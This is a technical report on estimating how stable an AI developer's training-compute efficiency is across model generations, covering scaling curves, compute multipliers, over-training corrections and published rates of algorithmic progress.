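# How stable an AI developer's compute efficiency is from one model generation to the next

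## What compute efficiency is and why it might change

An AI developer's compute efficiency is the benchmark performance it gets from a given amount of training computation. It matters most when outsiders know little else about a model. Suppose a developer discloses how much computation it used to train a new language model but keeps the model in-house, where outsiders can't test it. They can still plot the test scores of the developer's earlier, public models against the computation used to train them. If the developer's compute efficiency hasn't changed, that plot gives a fair estimate of the new model's performance. If it has changed, the estimate will be wrong, and the likely size of the error depends on how much compute efficiency tends to change from one model to the next.

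In this report, a family is a developer's line of models, such as Meta's Llama, and a generation is a set of models within the family that the developer trained at several sizes with a common recipe, such as Llama 2. Researchers often use "family" for what this report calls a generation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) treats Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3 as three families, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) defines a scaled model family as models that differ only in size and in the amount of training text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right.

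### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Outsiders usually estimate it with a rule from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model makes a prediction for one token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of six. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

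The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for methods of scaling analysis, gives a fuller formula with a term for the length of the text. The omitted amount is usually small, and in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) it is about 2% of the pretraining total. Researchers also differ on whether to count embeddings, the tables that link each token in the vocabulary to a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of N, while later work on the "Chinchilla" scaling laws counted them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces how the two conventions lead to different totals. The choice hardly matters for a big model, but it matters more for a small one. One embedding table for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is about 0.5% of the 405-billion-parameter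 model and 6.5% of the 8-billion one.

The error can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters, the ones used for each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total would overestimate compute by a factor of 18.

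The usual count of training compute covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage produces a base model. Post-training covers all later tuning and reinforcement learning, which makes the model follow instructions and often improves its coding and reasoning. It took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), so leaving it out barely changes the total. But the pretraining count would substantially understate the total for a developer that put a large share of its computation into reinforcement learning.

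Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is harder to account for because the other model's compute usually isn't counted. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from its R1 series into V3 during post-training, and the cost table for V3 has no line for training R1. A finished model can therefore look efficient partly because some of the compute behind it was used to train a different model. Comparing base models with base models removes part of this problem, but pretraining data can also include text from other models.

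### The curve within one generation

Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls as a power law in compute. With the best split between model size and data, each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, so going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by the same percentage as going from 10^23 to 10^24.

Benchmark scores also improve as loss falls, though less regularly. The model puts more probability on correct answers, so it gets more questions right. The score starts near the level of guessing, climbs, and flattens as it nears 100%, forming an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Taking the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1−p)) for a score p, makes the curve nearly straight.

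For example, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for four base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. The compute figures below use the 6ND rule.

| Llama 2 model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3% | −0.19 |
| 13B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| 34B | 4.1 × 10^23 | 62.6% | 0.52 |
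| 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 68.9% | 0.80 |

The best straight line through these points rises by about 0.95 log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. It passes through a score of roughly 48% at 10^23 FLOP and 71% at 10^24. This fitted relation is the generation's compute-to-capability curve, and two numbers describe it:

log-odds of score = level + slope × log10(C / C₀)

On a graph of score against log compute, the level is the height of the line at C₀, a reference amount of compute best chosen within the range of the available models. The slope is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute. A better training recipe might raise the whole line, so that the gain is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale. Or it might tilt the line, so that small models score about the same as before and large ones score higher. Drift is a change in the line's level, slope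 or both from one generation to the next.

The distinction between errors in slope and errors in level matters because a forecast usually extends well beyond the old data. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used about 45 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, or 1.65 factors of ten. A slope error of 0.2 log-odds per factor of ten would have no effect at Llama 2's compute but would shift the forecast by 0.33 log-odds at Llama 3's, enough to turn 80% into 85%. An error in level stays the same size in log-odds at any amount of compute.

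Ruan and colleagues found some evidence that such lines are straight. They gathered 77 base models from 21 families (in the narrow sense) and reduced eight benchmarks to a few underlying measures, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family that had a controlled recipe, this first measure rose linearly with log compute, with R² (the share of variation the line explains) above 0.9. This is encouraging, but less impressive than it sounds, because many generations contain only three to five models and almost any three rising points lie near some line.

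The same scarcity makes slopes hard to estimate. *Sloth* (2024), which introduces a method for predicting several benchmarks at once, notes that letting both level and slope vary by family makes estimation hard or even impossible when each family has few members. An analyst may have to assume that all families share the same slope, and a real change in slope will then look like a change in level.

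The straight line is also only one possible shape for the trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead models the negative logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute, after correcting for guessing. Both shapes can fit the middle of a benchmark's range, but they can diverge near its floor or ceiling, and forecasts for much larger models often fall near the ceiling.

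Developers can forecast a new model's performance better than outsiders can. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a two-step forecast. The team first related compute to the loss on correct benchmark answers, using models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, and then related that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast extrapolated across nearly four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. For the second step, the team included Llama 2 models, despite their different data and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). For the first step, which depends on compute efficiency, it used only small models that it had trained on the new data. Outsiders don't have such models, so they have to use the previous generation instead.

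### What a developer can change

Data is probably the first place to look for changes in compute efficiency. Llama 3 kept close to the architecture of its predecessors, and the Llama Team credits its gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale. In experiments that Choshen and colleagues collected, removing duplicates from the Pythia models' training text lowered loss by roughly 5%, and doubling the training tokens of a 400-million-parameter model lowered it by about 4%. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that cleaning data can sometimes lower loss as much as doubling the compute.

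The tokenizer also matters, though the 6ND rule doesn't account for it. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so the model reads about 24% more text for the same number of operations.

A change in architecture can also affect compute efficiency. Moving from a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, to a mixture of experts can add capacity without adding operations per token. Llama 2 used a standard optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, called AdamW, and a replacement that reached the same loss in fewer steps would raise compute efficiency. Fixing a mistake would also raise it. Choshen and colleagues note that Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model exists in two versions, because its developers corrected inconsistencies in their code, and that the two differ in loss by 40%.

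Numerical precision is a more ambiguous case. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits, which speeds up the arithmetic and saves memory but doesn't change the number of operations. Lower precision therefore improves efficiency per FLOP only if it somehow improves learning, and it could slightly harm learning instead.

The split of compute between model size and training tokens can make efficiency appear to drift even when the quality of the recipe hasn't changed. For any compute budget, some combination of size and data minimises loss. Developers often deliberately over-train small models, using far more text than is optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. All four Llama 2 models saw 2 trillion tokens, so the 7B model got about 290 tokens per parameter and the 70B model about 29. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts the 405-billion-parameter flagship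 near the optimum and the smaller models well past it. Compute alone doesn't show whether a model was over-trained, as *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) points out. Its fits to benchmark loss were worse on every task when they used compute instead of separate figures for size and tokens. Over-training a generation's small models more heavily lowers the left end of its curve and so makes the slope steeper, even if nothing else has changed.

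Much of a training recipe consists of judgments about filtering, mixing and tuning, so it seems plausible that a developer's efficiency could also fall, or at least stop improving, if the people who made those judgments left. Outsiders would find this almost impossible to test, since a new team would normally bring new data and a new architecture too.

None of this settles how large drift should be. Some continuity is likely because developers reuse earlier work. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues kept Llama 1's tokenizer and most of its architecture and training settings. Choshen and colleagues found "dramatic differences" in scaling parameters between families, yet they could sometimes predict a large model's loss from a single smaller one plus parameters borrowed from elsewhere. Their error was below 1% for Olmo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, but 37% for Meta's older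 OPT family when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters to 175 billion. Steady improvement is also plausible, since developers can read each other's papers and have a strong incentive to adopt what works. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates such shared progress from effects specific to a company or a model. A developer whose efficiency never improved would be falling behind, so zero drift is a poor default assumption. If the drift were predictable, a forecaster could correct for it and do almost as well as with no drift.

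### Efficiency per parameter and per dollar

Developers often claim that a new model is more efficient without specifying what they are dividing by. A model that matches an older one at a tenth of the size is more efficient per parameter, which is what matters to users who pay to run it, but it may have needed just as much training compute.

In the table that Ruan and colleagues compiled, Llama 3 8B scores 66.5% on MMLU, against 43.8% for Llama 2 7B, a model of nearly the same size. But Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than eight times as much as Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 70B, at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, is a fairer comparison per FLOP. Llama 3 8B scores lower than Llama 2 70B on MMLU (66.5% to 69.8%) and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (82.0% to 87.3%), but higher on the programming test HumanEval (38.4% to 29.9%). This comparison understates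 what the Llama 3 recipe could have done with that much compute, because Meta deliberately trained the 8B model on more data than is compute-optimal for its size. Even so, most of the gain per parameter came from using more training compute.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures a model's "capability density", which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it, divided by the number it has. The highest density among open base models doubled about every 3.3 months. Part of such a rise can come from over-training, so density is a poor stand-in for efficiency per FLOP. The trend also doesn't extend to factual recall, although small models have improved at many other tasks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which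 is statistically indistinguishable from zero and well below the 1.29 implied by the densing law.

Efficiency per dollar also depends on the price and speed of hardware. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and excludes earlier research and experiments. Several of the advances in its report, including FP8 arithmetic and a method for overlapping computation with communication between chips, perform the same operations faster, which lowers the cost but leaves the compute-to-capability curve unchanged. Others, such as training the model to predict several tokens ahead, improved benchmark scores and so can raise the curve. A forecaster who starts from declared FLOP needs to count only the second kind of advance, and headlines about a cheap model don't distinguish between the two.

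## Measuring the change between two generations

On a graph of benchmark score against log compute, an analyst can measure the gap between two generations' curves vertically or horizontally. The vertical gap is the difference in score at the same compute. The horizontal gap gives the compute multiplier, or how many times as much training compute the older generation would need to match the newer one. A multiplier of 1 means no change, and a multiplier below 1 means the newer generation is less efficient. A forecaster who wants to predict a score needs the vertical gap, but the multiplier is easier to compare across benchmarks. Analysts can also compare the multiplier with progress across the whole field, which researchers usually express as a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

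### Matched compute and matched performance

The simplest method is to find one model from each generation with nearly the same training compute and compare their scores. Alibaba's Qwen 72B and its successor, Qwen1.5 72B, are unusually well matched. In Ruan and colleagues' table, they have the same number of parameters and the same 3 trillion training tokens, so training each took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. They score 77.4% and 77.2% on MMLU, which suggests that efficiency didn't change. On HumanEval, however, the score rose from 37.2% to 45.1%. That is a gain of only 13 problems out of 164, and some of it could be luck.

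Most pairs match less well. Llama 1 13B and Llama 2 7B took similar amounts of compute (7.8 × 10^22 and 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), and the newer model scores lower on MMLU (43.8% against 47.6%), HellaSwag and HumanEval. Meta used about the same compute to train a smaller model on much more text (286 tokens per parameter, up from 77), so the lower scores don't show that its recipe got worse. A fair comparison has to correct for this difference.

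The second method is to find an older and a newer model with the same score and divide the older model's compute by the newer one's. Exact ties are rare, so this usually requires interpolation. Qwen 7B scored 59.8% on MMLU after about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Qwen1.5 4B scored 56.5% and Qwen1.5 7B scored 62.0%. Interpolating linearly between them in log-odds gives 59.8% at about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the multiplier is about 0.9, again close to no change.

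*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to measure the benefit of techniques that developers add after training, such as access to a search engine. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the estimated training compute a model would need to match the technique's improved performance without using the technique, divided by the training compute it actually used. Often the data give only a lower bound. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute, so the comparison shows only that the gain was more than 20. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on drift whenever a developer's new model beats one of its older models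 that was trained with more compute.

Two models that match on one benchmark may not match on others. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the tuning behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would, but gave no benefit on many other language benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 matches Llama 2 7B on MMLU with about 1/72 of the training compute. But on XWinograd, a multilingual test with two options per question, Phi-1.5 scores 51%, barely better than guessing, while Llama 2 7B scores 75%. Ruan and colleagues point out that Phi-1.5's compute figure also excludes the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.

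### From a score gap to a multiplier

When no suitable pair exists, the older generation's fitted curve can stand in for the missing model. Write β for the slope of that curve, in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new model with compute C scores δ log-odds above the curve. The older generation would reach the same score with M times as much compute, where

level + β × log10(MC/C₀) = level + β × log10(C/C₀) + δ

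The level and C cancel, leaving β × log10(M) = δ, and so

M = 10^(δ/β)

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses this conversion to turn differences between periods and developers into multiples of compute.

Suppose a new model scores 60% where the old curve predicts 50%. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5), or 0.405 log-odds. The same paper estimates a slope of 0.789 across 809 models and 0.467 across the 61 larger models from major developers. The multiplier is 3.3 with the first slope and 7.4 with the second. It is larger with the shallower slope because the same gain in score takes more compute.

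The estimated slopes are uncertain. Moving the 0.789 slope up or down by one standard error (0.192) gives multipliers from 2.6 to 4.8. Doing the same with the 0.467 slope (standard error 0.116) gives multipliers from 5 to 14. An analyst therefore needs to know the slope about as precisely as the score.

The estimated multiplier between the two Qwen 72B models depends heavily on the benchmark. On MMLU, the curve through the first generation's three models gives a multiplier of 0.94. On HumanEval, the first generation gained only about 0.2 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, so the newer model's 13 extra problems translate into a multiplier of about 30. That would mean the older recipe needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match the newer model's score. More likely, HumanEval can't measure compute efficiency for these models, because their scores on it barely depend on compute.

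Slopes also vary greatly between tasks. In Ruan and colleagues' published fits, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 5.5 on three-digit subtraction but by 0.98 on AgentBoard, a test of models acting as agents. A gain of 0.405 log-odds would mean a multiplier of 1.2 on subtraction and 2.6 on AgentBoard.

The gap and the slope have to be on the same scale. The two slopes from the 809-model study apply to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing. On a test with four options per question, that correction turns 50% into 33% and 60% into 47%, which widens the gap from 0.405 to 0.56 log-odds. It also steepens the slope of Llama 2's MMLU scores from 0.95 to 1.28, so the multiplier is about 2.7 with or without the correction. Combining the corrected gap with the uncorrected slope would give 3.9.

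A single multiplier describes the change fully only if the two curves are parallel. If the slope rose from 0.95 to 1.10, the multiplier would grow by a factor of 1.4 with every tenfold increase in compute, so it would have to be reported with the amount of compute at which it holds. A forecaster who converts a score gap into a multiplier and later back with the same slope recovers the original gap, even if the slope is wrong. But the wrong slope would still distort any extrapolation to more compute and any comparison with someone else's multiplier.

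### Equivalent compute from several benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues offer a third method, which draws on several benchmarks at once. It has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks and apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores along which models differ most. In their data, three components cover about 97% of the variation. The first is roughly a general average, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.
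2. Choose a task of interest and fit weights that combine the components into a single capability number, P, which predicts the log-odds of success on that task.
3. Within one reference generation, fit the line P = w × log C + b.
4. For any other model, calculate P from its benchmark scores and solve for the compute at which the reference line reaches it: log C̄ = (P − b)/w.

C̄ is the model's equivalent compute, the FLOP that the reference generation would need to match it. Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as the reference, so they express every model's ability in Llama 2 FLOP. To measure drift, an analyst would use the developer's older generation as the reference and divide the newer model's C̄ by the compute actually used to train it.

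The main advantage of the first component is that it keeps rising across about five orders of magnitude of compute. HellaSwag and MMLU each cover less of that range, because large models bunch near the top of HellaSwag and small ones do no better than guessing on MMLU. Combining benchmarks should also reduce the effect of an odd result on any one of them, such as Qwen's on HumanEval.

Small generations remain a problem for this method, because the reference line is still usually fitted to three to five models. Llama 2 has only three in the table. Ruan and colleagues found good linear fits within generations, but a good fit doesn't guarantee good extrapolation. They typically needed at least five models to forecast task performance from compute within a single generation. Even with that many, the forecasts for Qwen1.5 and OPT were each accurate on one task and poor on another.

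Ruan and colleagues based their more impressive forecasts on the new models' scores on standard benchmarks, which someone who knows only a model's declared compute doesn't have. In May 2024 they published predictions for models that didn't yet exist, and in September they checked them against 20 new ones, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions were reasonably accurate. When they predicted from compute instead, pooling models from different developers, the errors were usually much larger. The success of the benchmark-based forecasts is evidence that abilities move together across benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer's efficiency stays stable.

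### Correcting for over-training

Every method described so far gives a misleading result if the developer over-trained one model much more than the other, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. The usual correction replaces the actual compute with the least compute that would give the same predicted loss.

This requires a formula for loss in terms of size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

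L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having only D tokens. Researchers took a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter from this work and the model it produced, Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

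The published coefficients fit the data poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded its coefficients too heavily. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted that paper's other two methods. The new fit gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed Chinchilla's overall guidance.

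The refitted coefficients are A = 482, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085 and b = 0.3658. For Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.173 and the data term is 0.032, for a total of 0.205. (E is the same for both models, so it drops out.) Reaching that total takes the least compute when the size term makes up b/(a+b) of it, or about 51%. Solving for N and D gives a model with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens, which would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. By this estimate, Meta used 5.5 times as much compute as it needed to reach that loss.

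The table gives the same calculation for two Llama 2 models, and repeats it with the original coefficients at full precision.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Actual compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal equivalent, refitted | Compute-optimal equivalent, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 6.6 × 10^22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
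| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 |

These differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion. If Llama 3 8B is compared with a line through the MMLU scores of Llama 2 7B and 70B, the multiplier is 0.8 without any correction, so Meta seems to have become slightly less efficient. The multiplier is 1.9 with the original coefficients and 4.2 with the refitted ones. The correction also flattens Llama 2's line, from 1.09 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute to 0.86 with the refitted coefficients, because it moves the 7B model far to the left and barely moves the 70B model.

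This correction is probably in the right direction, but its size is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and Llama 3 8B was trained on 30 times the top of that token range. The coefficient on the data term, which matters most for such a model, is also poorly known. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293.

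There is some evidence on how far such formulas can be extrapolated. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used experiments that took 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. That is encouraging for a model like Llama 2 7B, but Llama 3 8B was trained at about 94 times the usual ratio. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that the standard fitting procedure overestimates the benefit of extra text in very data-heavy runs. If that holds for Llama 3 8B, its true loss is higher than the formula predicts and the correction should be even larger. A close fit within the tested range is little assurance of accuracy outside it. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), the formula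 explained 99.5% of the variation, yet its error was roughly three times as large in far extrapolation as in interpolation.

The coefficients are also specific to one developer's data, tokenizer and training recipe. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work at DeepSeek which found that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Ideally an analyst would fit a separate formula for each generation, but released models rarely allow it. The Llama 2 models, for example, were all trained on the same amount of text, so they can't be used to estimate how loss depends on it. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that the coefficients are also almost impossible to determine from runs that all use the same ratio of tokens to parameters. In their experiments, which used very small models, sets of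 runs with varied ratios gave better predictions 97% of the time.

Comparisons that hardly need the correction are often better. The two Qwen 72B models have identical sizes and token counts, so any reasonable formula adjusts both equally. *InfoLaw* (2026) suggests that something similar holds for whole generations, because over-training a set of models more heavily shifted the scaling curve but left it nearly parallel. Two generations over-trained to the same degree should therefore be comparable without much adjustment. Comparison is harder when over-training varies within a generation, as in Llama 2, or rises sharply between generations, as from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

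### Where the data come from

Parameter and token counts come mostly from developers' own reports. An error in either carries over to the multiplier. If a new model was trained on twice as many tokens as its developer stated, the true multiplier is half the calculated one. Some developers don't disclose these figures, and the table from Ruan and colleagues has no compute entry for Mistral 7B.

The 809-model study took most of its scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested open models in a uniform way until March 2025. The leaderboard didn't list training tokens, so the researchers collected those by hand from model pages, papers and Epoch AI, which maintains databases of AI models and benchmark results. For 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. They call these estimates very uncertain, but their main patterns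 held when they left those models out. The 809 models are also not all independent, since 770 of the leaderboard entries trace back to only 211 base models.

Benchmark scores also depend on whether the prompt includes solved examples. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI gives no examples and the Open LLM Leaderboard gave four. Davidson and colleagues estimated that adding solved examples improved results on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would, though the gain was smaller on other benchmarks. An analyst who took the older generation's scores from one source and the newer generation's from the other could mistake a change of prompt for a large change in efficiency.

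Even small differences in the testing software (the "harness") can affect the measured slope between two models. Meta reported MMLU scores of 45.3% for Llama 2 7B and 68.9% for the 70B model, while the leaderboard figures are 43.8% and 69.8%. The two sources differ by at most 1.5 points for each model, but in opposite directions, so the slope is 0.98 with Meta's scores and 1.09 with the leaderboard's. It is safest to take both generations' scores from one independent source, as Ruan and colleagues mostly did.

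Training is also noisy. Choshen and colleagues report that repeating a training run from a different random starting point can change the loss by up to 4%. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues found, a tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by about 11%, so a 4% reduction is equivalent to using about 2.2 times as much compute. This conversion is rough and 4% is the top of the range, but an efficiency multiplier of 1.5 from a single pair of models could easily be due to chance.

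Fitting a curve through several models averages out some of this noise, but less than the quality of the fit suggests. The line through Llama 2's four MMLU scores explains 98% of their variation, but with so few points, a standard 95% confidence interval for its slope runs from 0.59 to 1.31. In the earlier example, where a model scores 60% and the curve predicts 50%, the uncertainty in the slope alone allows multipliers from 2.0 to 4.9. Choshen and colleagues also found that a single outlier model can cause large errors in a fit, and that in small families extra compute doesn't reliably reduce them. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about how to fit a curve can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers don't report those choices in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

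If a generation has only three or four models, it is probably worth using the slope from a larger set, as long as the analyst also shows how the multiplier changes across a plausible range of slopes.

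## How fast the whole field improves

Doubling compute efficiency between two generations is good progress if other developers improved 1.5x over the same period, but poor progress if they improved 4x. Judging one developer's change in efficiency therefore requires knowing how fast the whole field improves. Researchers call this rate algorithmic progress, although most estimates also include gains from better data. At a rate of 3x a year, a new model needs a third of the compute that an equally good model needed a year earlier.

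Published estimates of the yearly improvement in compute efficiency range from about 2x to 60x. Some of that spread is statistical error, but much of it arises because the studies measure different things.

### Language-modelling loss from 2012 to 2023

The usual historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and held fixed the loss on standard collections of text, mainly Wikipedia articles. Their method starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss in terms of parameters N and training tokens D, and replaces both with "effective" quantities that grow with a model's publication date t:

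N_eff = N × e^(g × t)

D_eff = D × e^(h × t)

A later model thus performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Since compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Compute efficiency therefore improved 2.7x a year, with a range from 1.8x to 5.3x.

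This estimate covers pretraining only and assumes that every developer has the same efficiency at any given date. Anson Ho, its joint first author, calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could have badly distorted the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. This could happen if, for example, a developer with an unusually good recipe enters the data late and the formula counts its advantage as progress over time.

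### Benchmarks and the choice of slope

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures progress on benchmarks instead of loss. A single benchmark rarely stays useful for more than a year or two, so the paper uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty. A model's expected score rises along an S-curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5's is 2.65.

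To separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the slope and b is the model's algorithmic quality. Models trained with the same recipe should share the same b, so the slope of a line through one generation gives k. They could then calculate b for all the other models and see how fast it rose among those that set new capability records. They left out models known to be distilled.

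Only three generations, all from Meta, had enough data to estimate a slope. The average slope was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

This is the same conversion from a score gap to a multiplier as before, and it is just as sensitive to the slope:

| Generation that supplies the slope | Slope k | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
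|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) |

The shallow Llama 3.1 slope raises the estimate in two ways. If the yearly gain stayed at 0.297, lowering the slope from 0.20 to 0.12 would raise the rate from 4.4x to 12x. A shallower slope also means that growth in compute explains less of the observed improvement, so more of it must come from algorithms.

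Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope than of the other two, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.46 units of capability in Llama 2 but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1. Over-training doesn't seem to explain the lower slope, since Meta heavily over-trained the small Llama 3 models, which should have made the curve steeper. If the difference is real, the slope changed a lot within a single model family. But each slope comes from just four models, so the difference could also be noise.

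The gain at fixed compute varies much less across the three slopes than the multiplier, from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year. This helps predict scores, although the confidence intervals around those gains run from 0.05 to 0.49.

Other choices in the same paper change the estimate about as much as the slope does. Including distilled models adds a fourth slope, 0.15 from Qwen 2.5, and gives about 5x a year. Using the models with the highest algorithmic quality, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9x. Estimating the slope from all models at once gives 2.7x for the most capable models (95% interval 1.1x to 6.5x) and 3.5x for those with the highest algorithmic quality (2.6x to 4.8x). These last two figures are probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a slope fitted across all of them attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from algorithms.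 A regression on compute and release date together gives 20x, but it has trouble separating their effects because compute rose over time.

### Catching up with the frontier

The highest of these rates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The estimate uses models from 2023 to 2025, with training compute from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. For each capability level, the analysis selects the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through those models over time.

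The slopes of the lines vary widely. Their median is 16x a year, while an average using the analyst's subjective weights is close to 60x. After also considering other evidence, MIRI expects about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. The figures include gains from post-training.

Ho and colleagues tried a similar method as a check on their main result. They got rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. They considered this method less reliable than their main one.

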